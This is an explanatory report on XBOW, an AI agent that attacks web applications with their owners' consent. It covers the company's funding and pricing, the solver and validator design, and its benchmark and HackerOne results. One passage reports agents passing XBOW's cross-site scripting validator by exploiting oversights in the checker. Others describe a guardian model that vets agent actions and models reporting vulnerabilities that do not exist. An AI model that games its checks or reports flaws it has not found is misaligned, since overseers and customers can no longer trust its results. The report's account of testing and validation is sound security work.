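# XBOW: an autonomous AI penetration tester and what its results show

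## The company and the work it automates

XBOW is a computer security company that sells an AI agent for breaking into web applications with their owners' permission. The agent uses language models to decide what to try next as it explores a customer's site, attacks it and reports the weaknesses it can prove. Oege de Moor, a former Oxford professor of computer science, started the company in January 2024. XBOW drew wide attention in June 2025, when de Moor announced in *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* (2025) that the agent had ranked above every human on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report security flaws to the companies responsible. Nine months later, investors valued XBOW at more than $1 billion.

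### Penetration tests, bug bounties and disclosure programs

XBOW wants to automate the penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The owner and the testers first agree on a scope, which sets out the addresses and accounts the testers may touch, when they may do so, and what they must leave alone. In a black-box test the testers see only what an outsider could see, while in a white-box test they also get the source code. They map the application and look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another customer's invoices. They then try to prove that each flaw is real by turning it into a working exploit, without doing the damage a criminal would do. Their report gives the steps to reproduce each finding, its likely consequences and a way to fix it. After the repairs, the testers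 often repeat the attacks to check that the fixes work.

All this takes skilled people a lot of time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, de Moor put the typical price of a test at about $18,000 and said that most firms therefore buy one only once or twice a year. XBOW (2025) later gave a range of $10,000 to $35,000 or more, with 35 to 100 days between scheduling and the final report. The company's buyer's guide, *Traditional Pentesting vs. AI-Assisted Pentesting* (2026), gives an average of about $30,000, although a table in the same guide puts that at the top of the ordinary range. These figures all come from a company that hopes to replace such tests, and cheaper ones exist. Another security vendor lists prices on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, from $5,000 for one simple web application to $15,000 for a complex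 one.

Testing is limited by staffing as well as money. *Partnering with XBOW*, Sequoia Capital's explanation of why it invested in the company, reports that nearly two-thirds of organisations said finding enough skilled people was their biggest problem in keeping up a testing program. Many firms also buy tests mainly to satisfy a regulation or an auditor, and an annual test is enough for that. It is much less useful to engineers, because a web application may change every week and the report describes only the version tested. De Moor's commercial argument is that if a test costs little and needs no appointment, a firm can run it after every change and fix flaws before they reach customers.

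A survey from late 2026 suggests that buyers are receptive to AI penetration testing. Intruder, which sells AI-powered tests, asked 500 leaders about their testing. *Quality Isn't The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 96% lacked sufficient coverage and 55% already used AI penetration testing.

Companies have two other ways to get strangers to look for flaws, and both matter to XBOW's history because HackerOne hosts them. A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. The company doesn't hire the researchers or pay them for time spent looking. Rewards can be large. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes Google's payment to a researcher known as Micky, who found a way out of the protective enclosure in which the Chrome browser runs web pages. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward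 Program Rules* make a reward unlikely for a bug in code that is no more than seven days old, because Google's own automated tools have often found it too. A vulnerability disclosure program, or VDP, gives outsiders a channel for reports, usually without payment. Reading the reports still costs the company money, and the vendor with the $5,000 test also sells a managed VDP at $11,988 for the first 75 submissions.

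Bounty programs differ most from a penetration test when no flaws are reported. In a bounty program, this may mean that the software is sound or that nobody has looked. A penetration tester who reports nothing has at least spent days trying, and de Moor acknowledged in the Sequoia Capital interview that customers pay partly for this reassurance. An automated tester therefore has to find real flaws and also give customers reason to believe that it would have found whatever a skilled person would.

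### De Moor and his team

As a professor at Magdalen College, Oxford, De Moor set up a research group on programming tools. Semmle, a company whose software searched source code for flaws, grew out of that group. Semmle's security researchers worked out by hand how an attacker could exploit the suspicious code that the software flagged. De Moor has said that he found it rather embarrassing to leave this step to people. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, bought Semmle and made its code analysis part of GitHub Advanced Security.

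At GitHub, de Moor moved to the research group GitHub Next and began working with language models. He tested one on programming questions he had used in interviews at Oxford. The model failed when given a single attempt but solved most of the questions when given a hundred or a thousand. In December 2020 he wrote a memo sketching what became GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types.

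Sources differ on de Moor's role in creating GitHub Copilot. Sequoia and XBOW's own press releases call him the "creator of GitHub Copilot", and some news reports repeat the label. In *Introducing XBOW* (2024), de Moor says he founded it. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, says he led its creation, while Naraine, in *Ex-GitHub Engineers Raise $20M to Enhance Pen-Testing with AI-Powered XBOW*, says only that he was "heavily involved". By de Moor's count, about ten people were on the team at launch, so "leader of the original team" is probably the fairest short description.

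Several of those people followed him. Albert Ziegler, from the Copilot group, works on getting more out of the language models. His posts in XBOW's *Resources* cover combining different models in one agent and why models report vulnerabilities that do not exist. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt came from academic research on security and AI, and wrote an early account of the agent's attacks on cryptography. The hacking expertise comes mainly through Nico Waisman, formerly a researcher at Semmle and then chief information security officer at the ride-hailing company Lyft. In *From HackerOne's leaderboard to the NYSE Floor* (2025), Waisman recalled that de Moor called him with the idea of fully autonomous security testing and that he agreed at once. Waisman now runs security at XBOW, and he hired the human hackers whose methods the agent learns from. Two early recruits, Diego Jurado and Joel Noguera, were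 already well known on HackerOne.

XBOW had 13 employees when it published its first results in the summer of 2024 and more than 250 by May 2026. They work remotely across the United States, Europe and Asia. De Moor lives in Malta, and GeekWire found that the official Seattle headquarters was a mailbox in a shared office. The team appears in public mostly at Black Hat and DEF CON, the hacker conferences held in Las Vegas each August. It invited visitors there in 2024 and ran the agent live in 2025.

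### Funding

XBOW's first outside money came in July 2024, when de Moor announced the investment in *Sequoia Capital leads $20M seed round in XBOW*. (The post is dated 2023, evidently by mistake, since the company did not exist then.) Individuals also invested, including Amjad Masad, founder of the coding company Replit, and Olivier Pomel, founder of the monitoring company Datadog.

When XBOW raised $75 million in June 2025, de Moor said the company had raised $117 million in total. He also mentioned an earlier Series A, led jointly by Sequoia and the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, but did not give its amount. Subtracting the $75 million and the $20 million seed round from the total would leave about $22 million for the Series A.

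| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investors | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | July 2024 | $20 million | Sequoia Capital | $20 million |
| Series A | By June 2025 | About $22 million (inferred) | Sequoia Capital, Nat Friedman | About $42 million |
| Series B | June 2025 | $75 million | Altimeter | $117 million |
| Series C | March 2026 | $120 million | DFJ Growth, Northzone | $237 million |
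| Series C extension | May 2026 | $35 million | None named | $272 million |

The later totals agree with press reports. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation* reports a total of $237 million after the March round, and SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million* reports more than $270 million after the extension. The valuation above $1 billion dates from March, when XBOW (2026) announced the Series C. Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026) presents the valuation as a sign of investors' enthusiasm for AI in cybersecurity generally.

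The extension brought in a different sort of investor, the investment arms of Accenture, Samsung, the chipmaker Nvidia and the security company SentinelOne. XBOW (2026) noted that several of the new shareholders were also customers. The testimonials in that announcement came from Samsung and SentinelOne, which both had a new financial interest in XBOW's success.

### What customers buy

In May 2026 XBOW counted more than 100 customers, among them the drug company Moderna and the Czech internet company Seznam. In late November 2026 it reported in its AWS Marketplace listing that more than 200 security teams used the product. The customer base probably grew, but a large company can have several security teams, so the two numbers don't establish that it doubled. XBOW has also been adding ways to sell its product. By June 2026 it had announced a connection to Microsoft's security products, a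 joint sales program with Amazon and a partnership with Samsung SDS, the Korean group's IT services company.

XBOW has changed its pricing several times. In 2024 de Moor was considering a subscription based on the number of engineers at the customer, with extra "attack hours" for deeper searches. In November 2025 XBOW launched a single test starting at $6,000, with a report within five business days. By June 2026 this service, now named *XBOW Lightspeed*, cost $4,000 on AWS Marketplace for a small application and $8,000 for a large one. XBOW described these tests as equal in depth to two and four weeks of manual testing, respectively.

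Those fixed prices lasted until mid-July 2026, according to *XBOW Pricing in 2026* (Sood, 2026). Sood works for CodeAnt AI, a competitor, and the article promotes its product, but it quotes XBOW's pages closely. XBOW's site now offers only a price quotation. The one public price is for a twelve-month package of "attack credits", which the agent uses up as it works. In April 2026 a package of 500 credits cost $25,000 on AWS Marketplace, or $50 a credit. By late November the package cost $50,000 there, and the listing no longer included the number of credits. As Sood points out, XBOW has not published how many credits an ordinary test uses, so an outsider cannot work out what one test costs.

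That makes the claim that XBOW is cheap hard to check. The old $4,000 test cost less than a quarter of de Moor's $18,000, but not much less than the simplest manual test on the market. Rivals now charge similar prices. Sood lists automated tests from Cobalt and Intruder at $3,500 and from Synack at $5,085. XBOW conceded in August 2026 that AI testing is not cheaper "by default". The better argument for it is that a customer who fixes a flaw can have the agent attack again, free and as often as necessary, whereas a firm of human testers has to schedule each retest.

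To start a test, a customer supplies the target, the scope and the objectives. According to XBOW's *AI Pentesting Hub*, customers can also provide source code, documentation and earlier test reports to help the agent decide where to look. XBOW returns evidence for each finding, an explanation of its impact and advice on fixing it. Since 2 November 2026, customers have also been able to generate their own reports, including a letter for auditors. The service covers web applications and the interfaces other programs use to connect to them, but not internal networks or cloud accounts.

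XBOW runs the agent on its own cloud service and does not give customers a copy. De Moor said this was because of the risk of misuse, since software that can break into a customer's website can also break into anyone else's. By running the agent itself, XBOW can require proof that the target belongs to the buyer.

Independent accounts from customers are scarce. In late November 2026, the AWS Marketplace listing had a single review, from a verified but anonymous buyer who gave it five stars. The buyer, which tests its software before release, reported that the agent now did most of the vulnerability assessment its engineers used to do by hand. It complained that permissions applied to the whole account rather than to single applications, and that engineers still had to reproduce each finding on their own machines. It also said that the agent found many vulnerabilities with little background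 information but did better with more, and wished that XBOW would explain how best to provide it.

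## How the agent finds and proves a vulnerability

### Choosing and mapping a target

Paying customers tell XBOW which application to test, but on HackerOne in 2025 the company had to choose among hundreds of thousands of possible targets. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company's staff automated much of this choice. They began with each program's rules on what outsiders may attack and how. Companies write these rules for people, so XBOW used language models to extract the scope and had staff tidy up the results. This did not always work, and one program that didn't allow automatic scanners removed XBOW.

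The company then expanded the list of permitted domains into subdomains and scored each site on factors such as login forms, the number of reachable pages, the underlying technology and any protective filters in front of the site. Large companies often run several copies of one site, for instance to try out changes, and a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others. XBOW compared the sites' text using SimHash, a method that gives similar texts similar fingerprints, and compared screenshots in much the same way. It could then treat a group of near-identical sites as one target. XBOW did this to make the most of limited resources, so its HackerOne record comes from sites where it expected to find vulnerabilities.

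Once it has a target, the agent maps it by recording the application's endpoints (the addresses where it accepts requests), the inputs each one takes and the ways of logging in. XBOW says that in one engagement it found 530 endpoints where the customer's team expected 15 to 30. The system's coordinator, which keeps track of the whole test, uses the map to decide what to attack and in what order.

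### The solver loop

The coordinator breaks the test into hundreds of narrow tasks and gives each to a solver. Each task specifies which part of the site to attack and which kind of flaw to look for, and the solver has to demonstrate that the flaw exists. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) compares the task to a challenge in a hacking contest.

A solver works in rounds. In each round, a language model reads the conversation so far and proposes one action, which may be a terminal command, a short Python program or a call to one of XBOW's hacking tools. XBOW's software checks the action, runs it and adds the result to the conversation. For example, a solver looking for a flaw in a search box might load the page, work out how the form sends its text, try unusual inputs and try another approach when the server rejects them.

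Ziegler and Knorps, in *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe*, describe a separate "guardian" that protects the customer's site by checking every proposed action against XBOW's safety policies, using both fixed rules and a language model. If the guardian blocks an action, the solver receives the reason and makes another plan. XBOW shuts down a solver that keeps proposing unacceptable actions. Language models make mistakes in this vetting. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model for which XBOW had tuned its prompts, correctly judged 90.1% of a set of borderline scripts.

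After a fixed number of rounds, typically 80, XBOW drops the solver and starts a fresh one. Ziegler acknowledges that some of the dropped solvers would have succeeded with more time. But a solver's conversation contains all its mistakes as well as its discoveries. If it wrongly concluded in round 12 that a login form was harmless, that conclusion stays in the model's input in every later round, and the model tends to build on it. A fresh solver starts without those mistakes and may look somewhere else. Restarting makes sense once a new solver is more likely to succeed in the next 80 rounds than the old one.

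Restarting also loses less useful work than it would in most other tasks. An agent that is writing a program usually gets closer to its goal with each step, whereas a solver spends most of its time on false leads. Models are also bad at giving up, which Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, attributes to training that rewards them for pleasing people.

The limit of 80 actions is arbitrary and suits some models better than others. Ziegler (2026), in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, found that a fixed number of rounds made one new model look weak because it did less in each round, although it got further than its predecessor on the same amount of text. XBOW's own benchmark still used this limit in May 2026.

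*We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) describes XBOW as thousands of short-lived agents, each with a narrow goal, under a coordinator that runs for the whole test. Two agents may get different results from the same task, so XBOW counts part of a site as covered only after at least four agents have examined it, according to *AI for Pentesting* (Ziegler, 2026). If each agent had an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, because agents that run on the same model tend to miss the same flaws.

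### Model alloys

In 2025, XBOW addressed those blind spots by putting two models in one solver, which Ziegler called a model alloy. Before each round, XBOW's software picks one of the models at random and sends it the whole conversation. The conversation has only one "assistant", so each model receives the other's messages labelled as its own. For example, Google's Gemini might continue a plan that Anthropic's Sonnet began three rounds earlier.

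Ziegler argues that this helps because a hard challenge takes a few good ideas with a lot of routine work in between. Suppose it takes five ideas, three that come easily to Sonnet and two that come easily to Gemini. Either model alone will probably get stuck, but an alloy has a fair chance of producing all five. An alloy also makes no more model calls than an ordinary solver. Asking both models in every round and picking the better answer would have multiplied the number of calls, and Ziegler preferred to use them for extra solvers.

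In July 2025 Ziegler published a comparison in which each arrangement had two solvers, and a challenge counted as solved if either of them succeeded:

| The two solvers | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Both Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% |
| Both Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| One Sonnet 4.0, one Gemini 2.5 Pro, working separately | 57.2% |
| Both an alloy of Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% |

The separate pair is the most informative comparison because it had access to both models and still did no better than two Sonnet solvers. The alloy's gain of about 11 percentage points must therefore come from having the models work in the same conversation. XBOW chose the challenges itself, but it released the data. Ziegler also reports that success rates rose from 25% to 40% and then to 55% that spring, but new models came out during the same months, so the table is better evidence for alloys.

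An alloy helps only if its models have difficulty with different challenges. Ziegler measured this with the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two models rank the challenges in the same order of difficulty. Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest correlation of the pairs he compared, at 0.46, and their alloy gained the most. Combining models from a single provider gained nothing. XBOW's alloys of Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0, and of Sonnet with Haiku, only matched the average of their two members. Ziegler concluded that these models were too similar, so one rarely produced an idea that the other didn't. A much weaker partner can even lower an alloy's performance.

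It isn't clear whether XBOW still builds solvers this way. The company still talks of a "model alloy", but Ziegler and Knorps use the term for a whole fleet of models and the software that sends each task to a suitable one. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* likewise describes using different models for reconnaissance, exploit crafting and validation. In 2025 Ziegler had considered this division of labour as an alternative to alloys and rejected it because it would add overhead. Neither later account mentions models taking turns in one conversation. XBOW still sees value in variety, since Ziegler and Knorps report that its models share only about a third of their findings.

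### Why most alarms would be false

A vulnerability reported by a solver is only a candidate, because language models often report flaws that do not exist. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* attributes this to pattern matching, in which a model infers a flaw because a response resembles past cases, without establishing what the server did. Letting the model run commands does not solve the problem. In his 2025 Black Hat talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that presented a password file as proof of a break-in. A quoting mistake in its command had caused it to read the file on its own machine.

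Asking a second model to judge the first one's claims helps less than one might expect, because real vulnerabilities are rare. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to a checker of vulnerabilities. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is real and that the checker is right 99% of the time, both when a flaw is real and when it isn't. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a candidate is real, given that the checker has approved it:

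P(real | approved) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

Only about 1% of the approved candidates are real, so an engineer would have to read about a hundred reports to find one genuine flaw. Out of a million candidates, 100 are real, and the checker approves 99 of them. It also wrongly approves 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false reports.

The one-in-10,000 rate is an illustration, not a measurement, and the share of reports that are false depends heavily on it. If solvers have already removed most of the bad candidates, so that one in ten is real, the same checker does much better, but about one in twelve of its reports is still false. If only one in 10,000 is real, keeping false reports to 1% requires a checker that wrongly approves no more than about one bad candidate in a million.

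In *AI for Pentesting*, Ziegler describes how XBOW checks an agent's work at each step as it looks for records that a user should not be able to open. The agent first has to find an endpoint, which the system verifies. It then has to find a reference to a record there, and the system verifies that the record can be opened. Next it looks for a record that it cannot open when logged out, and so on. Each check removes some bad candidates, so a larger share of those that reach the final check are real.

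### Evidence that ordinary code can check

For many kinds of flaw, XBOW uses a validator written in ordinary code, not a language model, to make the final decision on whether a vulnerability is real. The solver has to supply evidence in a form that XBOW specifies, and the validator tests it. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Dolan-Gavitt as hoping he had given his audience good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". He acknowledged that this might change, since Google and OpenAI had just achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work.

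The most convincing evidence is a canary, a hard-to-guess string that XBOW or the site's owner plants where only a successful attack can reach it. Where it goes depends on the flaw:

- To test for flaws that let an attacker read files or run commands, the canary goes in a file outside the folders that the web server publishes.
- To test for SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database query, it goes in a database table.
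- To test for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server to fetch something on their behalf, it goes on an internal server that outsiders can't reach.

Customers who plant their own canaries enter them in XBOW's console. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the company keeps them from the agents by giving the coordinator only each canary's location and hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original string. XBOW compares whatever an agent brings back with that hash.

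Canaries of this kind need the owner's cooperation, which a bug bounty hunter does not have. Without them, the validator has to look for a visible effect of the attack. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a site to run a script in another visitor's browser. To prove this, the solver supplies a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that a particular message appears and comes from the target site. A similar check covers open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site's address to send visitors elsewhere. The browser has to start on the target site and finish on a domain XBOW has chosen.

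Some flaws don't change the page but do change how long the server takes to reply. For a suspected SQL injection, XBOW can ask the solver for two requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five. The validator sends both and measures the difference. XBOW used timing this way on Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronises email and calendars with phones. An agent suspected an SQL injection because the login behaved oddly, and the system reported it only after the delays were shown to be repeatable and different from those for harmless inputs.

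The check for cache poisoning takes more steps. Many sites keep copies of their pages in a cache to serve later visitors quickly, and an attacker may be able to make the cache store an error page instead. The validator sends the normal request ten times to find out which responses are stable, triggers the error, and then checks whether a normal request now gets the error too. It uses a separate copy in the cache so that real visitors don't see the error page.

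Such simple checks are useful because the solver is more adaptable than a conventional scanner. If a site accepts input only in an unusual encoding, the solver has to work that out, while the validator measures the delay as before.

XBOW has to decide how much proof to require. Dolan-Gavitt's example is a flaw that lets an attacker read any file on a server. A lenient validator accepts one request that returns a well-known system file. This proof is easy to provide, but a page that merely looks like the file might also pass. A strict validator requires a program that takes any filename and returns that file from the server. This lets through far fewer false claims but also rejects some real flaws, such as one that exposes only certain files.

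Agents also sometimes pass a validator without finding a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt described three such cases, all involving the browser check for cross-site scripting. Each time, the agent produced the expected signal by exploiting an oversight in XBOW's checker, such as a browser protection that the developers had switched off. He remarked that cheating is easier than finding a zero-day. Cheating is much harder with canaries. A randomly generated identifier has about 5 × 10^36 possible values, so an agent cannot guess one and has to read it somewhere. It might still read it in the wrong place, so XBOW tells customers to keep canaries out of logs, error messages and any source code they provide.

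### Intended behaviour, access control and business logic

Retrieving a canary proves that the agent could read something, but not that the owner wanted to prevent it. The web applications on many home storage devices deliberately let their users read every file on the machine, so an agent that retrieves a canary from one of these has used an intended feature rather than found a vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt counted such cases as a kind of false positive that his validators could not rule out.

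Access-control errors pose the same difficulty in a more serious form. A common one, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), lets a customer open someone else's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The server returns an ordinary page, which might be the correct response in another application. Alvaro Muñoz, who works on this problem at XBOW, once spent about an hour on a single suspected IDOR, reading public documentation and asking around to learn what the application was supposed to do. Language models also struggle with this judgement. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, from the code-analysis vendor Semgrep, cites an earlier Semgrep study in which 78% of the IDORs that Claude reported were false positives.

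Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, explains how XBOW changed its design to deal with this. At first, one agent looked for IDORs and an AI validator listed arguments for and against each one before deciding. This worked better than the team expected, but the validator had no information about how the application was meant to behave. XBOW therefore added agents that log in under different roles, such as user, manager and administrator, browse without attacking anything, and record what each role can and cannot do. The validator then checks whether a suspicious access fits what these agents observed for that role or crosses a boundary between roles.

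Muñoz reports that false positives fell significantly but gives no figures. The method makes sense, but it infers what the owner intended from what the application already does. If a site mistakenly shows the payroll to every employee through an ordinary menu, the exploring agents could record that as normal. An AI validator can also be too strict. XBOW found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview rejected false positives better than many earlier models but sometimes threw out real flaws whose evidence didn't formally meet the criteria.

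AI agents now validate most of the categories of flaw that XBOW reports. XBOW's *Vulnerability classification* lists 15 categories that ordinary code confirms and 39 that AI agents confirm, and XBOW acknowledges that false positives are possible in those 39. The 15 include cross-site scripting, SQL injection and most of the other classic web flaws, so code may well confirm a larger share of findings than of categories. The list is hard to reconcile with XBOW's broader claims. On its product page, XBOW says that it confirms findings in all generally available categories deterministically, meaning with ordinary code, yet 35 of the 39 AI-checked categories are generally available. In March 2026 Ziegler also wrote of "zero false positives".

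The only outside measurement suggests that XBOW's actual false-positive rate is low but not zero. Aikido, a competitor, hired the security consultancy Doyensec to run both companies' products on two applications and check every finding by hand. Doyensec confirmed 31 of XBOW's findings and put XBOW's false-positive rate at 3%, which would be about one false report.

Business logic errors are mistakes in an application's own rules, such as a shop that accepts the same discount code twice. Canaries can catch some of them if a person who knows the application plants the string somewhere meaningful, such as another user's private profile or an administrator page. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that this works for flaws that reveal confidential information. The discount error reveals nothing, so there is nowhere to put a canary. XBOW's *Attack types* lists application-specific canaries and IDOR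 testing, which is still a preview feature, as options that only enterprise customers can switch on.

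## Results on benchmarks, open-source software and HackerOne

### The 2024 trial

XBOW published its first results in July 2024. De Moor reported that the agent solved 75% of 543 exercises from PortSwigger, PentesterLab and other companies that train security professionals. A language model may have seen solutions to such exercises during training, so XBOW also commissioned 104 new ones from penetration testing firms. Each is a small web application with a deliberate flaw that the agent had to exploit to obtain a hidden flag. The agent solved 85% of the new exercises.

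XBOW gave the same 104 exercises to five professional testers, who each had 40 hours to solve as many as they could. Federico Muttis, the most senior, with more than 20 years' experience, solved 85%, the same as the agent. The next best tester solved 59%. Together, the five solved 87.5%, or 91 exercises, so the other four added only about three to Muttis's total. The agent finished in 28 minutes. According to XBOW, it beat all five testers on the easy and medium exercises and came second to Muttis on the hard ones.

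The company announced that its agent now matched a top human penetration tester, which is more than the trial can support. XBOW ran the trial itself, and Muttis was the only tester of his rank, so the comparison with top testers depends on one man's score. The participants also knew that every application contained a flaw and a flag. A customer's application may contain no serious flaw or a dozen, and the tester has no way to know when to stop looking. A fairer conclusion is that the agent could exploit known kinds of web flaw in small applications about as often as one very experienced person.

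The comparison of times also needs care. Spread over 104 exercises, 28 minutes is about 16 seconds each, so the agent almost certainly worked on many at once. Elapsed time matters to a customer waiting for a report, but it doesn't show how much computing the agent used, and XBOW gave no figure for that.

### How far others have solved the exercises

XBOW released the 104 exercises in November 2024. *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) presented them as a way for buyers to check vendors' inflated claims. Academic researchers and rival companies soon adopted them. By July 2026, AI systems could solve nearly all of them.

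| System | Source code during the attack? | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's agent, 2024 | No | 85% |
| Best human tester, 2024 | No | 85% |
| MAPTA with GPT-5 | No | 76.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | No | 67.3% (average of two runs) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | No | 92.3% (average of two runs) |
| Mako | No | 100% |
| Shannon Lite | Yes | 96.2% |

The Codex results are the strongest evidence against the idea that scoring 85% requires a specialised product. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools. They did not add the security planners, specialist sub-agents and ready-made attack routines found in dedicated hacking systems. With GPT-5.5, Codex beat XBOW's 2024 score for about $70 for the whole set. Adding security instructions to the GPT-5 version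 lowered its score. Specialised software seems to help when the model stays the same. MAPTA, which David and Gervais (2025) describe in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, scored about ten percentage points more than Codex when both used GPT-5, but switching Codex to GPT-5.5 raised its score by 25 points.

Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the exercises, which had been public for well over a year. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag for each run, so a model could not succeed by repeating an old one, but it might still have learned how a particular exercise works. They also had to repair about 40 of the applications to get them to run.

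Mako's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the system was tested on the same exercises that guided the development of its tools. Narisetty and Kore (2026) explain in *Mako* that whenever the system failed an exercise, it diagnosed the failure, built or improved a tool and tried again. This process produced about 50 of its tools. They are supposed to be general, but Mako might do much worse on applications it had not practised on.

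Shannon Lite, a competing AI tester, had access to the source code, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others. According to Shannon's documentation, its developers first removed hints from the code, including comments that explained the flaws and variables with names like "isVulnerable". An agent with access to the original code would have an easier task than it would with a real customer's code.

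A flag also shows whether an agent succeeded but not where it went wrong. Researchers solved 30 of the exercises by hand for *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) so that they could check an agent's progress against the correct steps.

### Unknown flaws on Docker Hub

XBOW next looked for flaws that nobody had planted. It collected details of about 25 million repositories on Docker Hub, a library of packaged software that anyone can download and run. It ranked them by signs of real use, such as downloads and recent updates, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each one looked like a mature web application suited to the planned attacks.

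XBOW ran the selected applications on its own machines, with canaries planted in them. It changed the default passwords because many agents would otherwise have "succeeded" by logging in as the administrator. It then attacked each application 100 times for each of four groups of flaws: reading files or running commands, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and server-side request forgery. The agents also received the application's files because Dolan-Gavitt had found that they did better with source code. A flaw counted the same whether the agents found it once in 100 attempts or every time. The campaign therefore shows what the agent could find with a large budget rather than what a customer could expect from one test.

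By August 2025 XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, and 22 had received CVEs. It had about 650 more still to report. Dolan-Gavitt said that the hardest part to automate was finding maintainers and sending them reports. Some maintainers did not reply. For example, XBOW had heard nothing 90 days after it reported that a demonstration application for the map server MapProxy let outsiders read its files. XBOW does not appear to have published a newer CVE total for the campaign.

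About half of the 174 flaws were cross-site scripting. Eleven, or around 6%, let an attacker run code on the server, which is usually much more serious. The affected software included widely used projects such as GeoServer and Apache Tomcat.

One of the 22 CVEs, CVE-2025-27888, concerns Apache Druid, a database for analysing large amounts of data. Druid can forward a request to one of its internal components. It built the destination address by joining text from the request to an address of its own, so an attacker could word the request to make Druid send it to a different server. This is dangerous because companies often protect internal servers lightly, assuming outsiders can't reach them. XBOW had put a canary on such a server, and the agent used Druid to retrieve it.

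The agent also bypassed the permission checks in Redmine, a project management system. XBOW's staff had planted canaries in it by hand to look for business logic errors.

This is better evidence than the 104 exercises, because nobody knew in advance whether there were any flaws or where they were. But as Waisman (2025) acknowledged in *XBOW on HackerOne*, open-source web applications tend to be smaller and simpler than the systems large companies run. The agents also had the source code. XBOW went to HackerOne to test the agent without either advantage.

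### The HackerOne record

XBOW led two HackerOne rankings in 2025. In June it ranked first in the United States. XBOW didn't state the period this ranking covered, but it said it had no backlog of undecided reports from earlier quarters, which suggests the ranking was quarterly. In August, Waisman wrote that XBOW had just reached first place globally for the second quarter. That quarter ended on 30 June, so the ranking presumably changed as companies reviewed reports from the spring.

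Neither announcement says whether the ranking covered paid bounty programs, unpaid VDPs or both. HackerOne awards reputation points for the number and complexity of the flaws a researcher gets resolved, and XBOW earned at least some of its standing in unpaid programs. HackerOne also separated companies from individuals in its bounty rankings around this time, so XBOW's global first place may have been among companies only.

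XBOW's June post gives the outcome of nearly 1,060 reports:

| Status in June 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged, mostly by VDPs | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New | 33 |
| Pending review | 125 |

Companies had decided on 886 of these submissions and had resolved or triaged 433 of them, or about 49%. These figures contradict the same post's claim that program owners confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue they could act on.

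The 49% figure somewhat understates XBOW's accuracy, since a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first. Counting duplicates as correct raises the share to 72%. XBOW also says many of the "informative" reports described flaws excluded by a program's rules, such as flaws in another company's software. Even so, more than a quarter of the decided reports described nothing the recipient wanted to fix.

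The severity figures also don't show how many critical flaws XBOW contributed. XBOW says that over the previous 90 days program owners classified its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. The total of 885 is about twice the number of reports that companies had resolved or triaged over the whole campaign, so the ratings must include duplicate, undecided or rejected reports.

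The number of reports is also not the same as the number of distinct flaws. XBOW's best-known find was a previously unknown vulnerability in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that lets employees connect to their company's network remotely. It affected more than 2,000 hosts. One flaw in a product like this can justify separate reports to many of the companies that use it.

### Criticism of the ranking

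XBOW described the agent as needing no human input, yet its staff helped choose the targets and checked every report before sending it. XBOW responds that HackerOne's policy on automated tools required the check and that the agent produced all the findings by itself. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor similarly says that people set the target and "off it goes". This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the agent finds flaws autonomously, but a less convincing defence of the ranking, because the reviewers could remove false reports before any company saw them. De Moor put the agent's false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. He also said that engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts.

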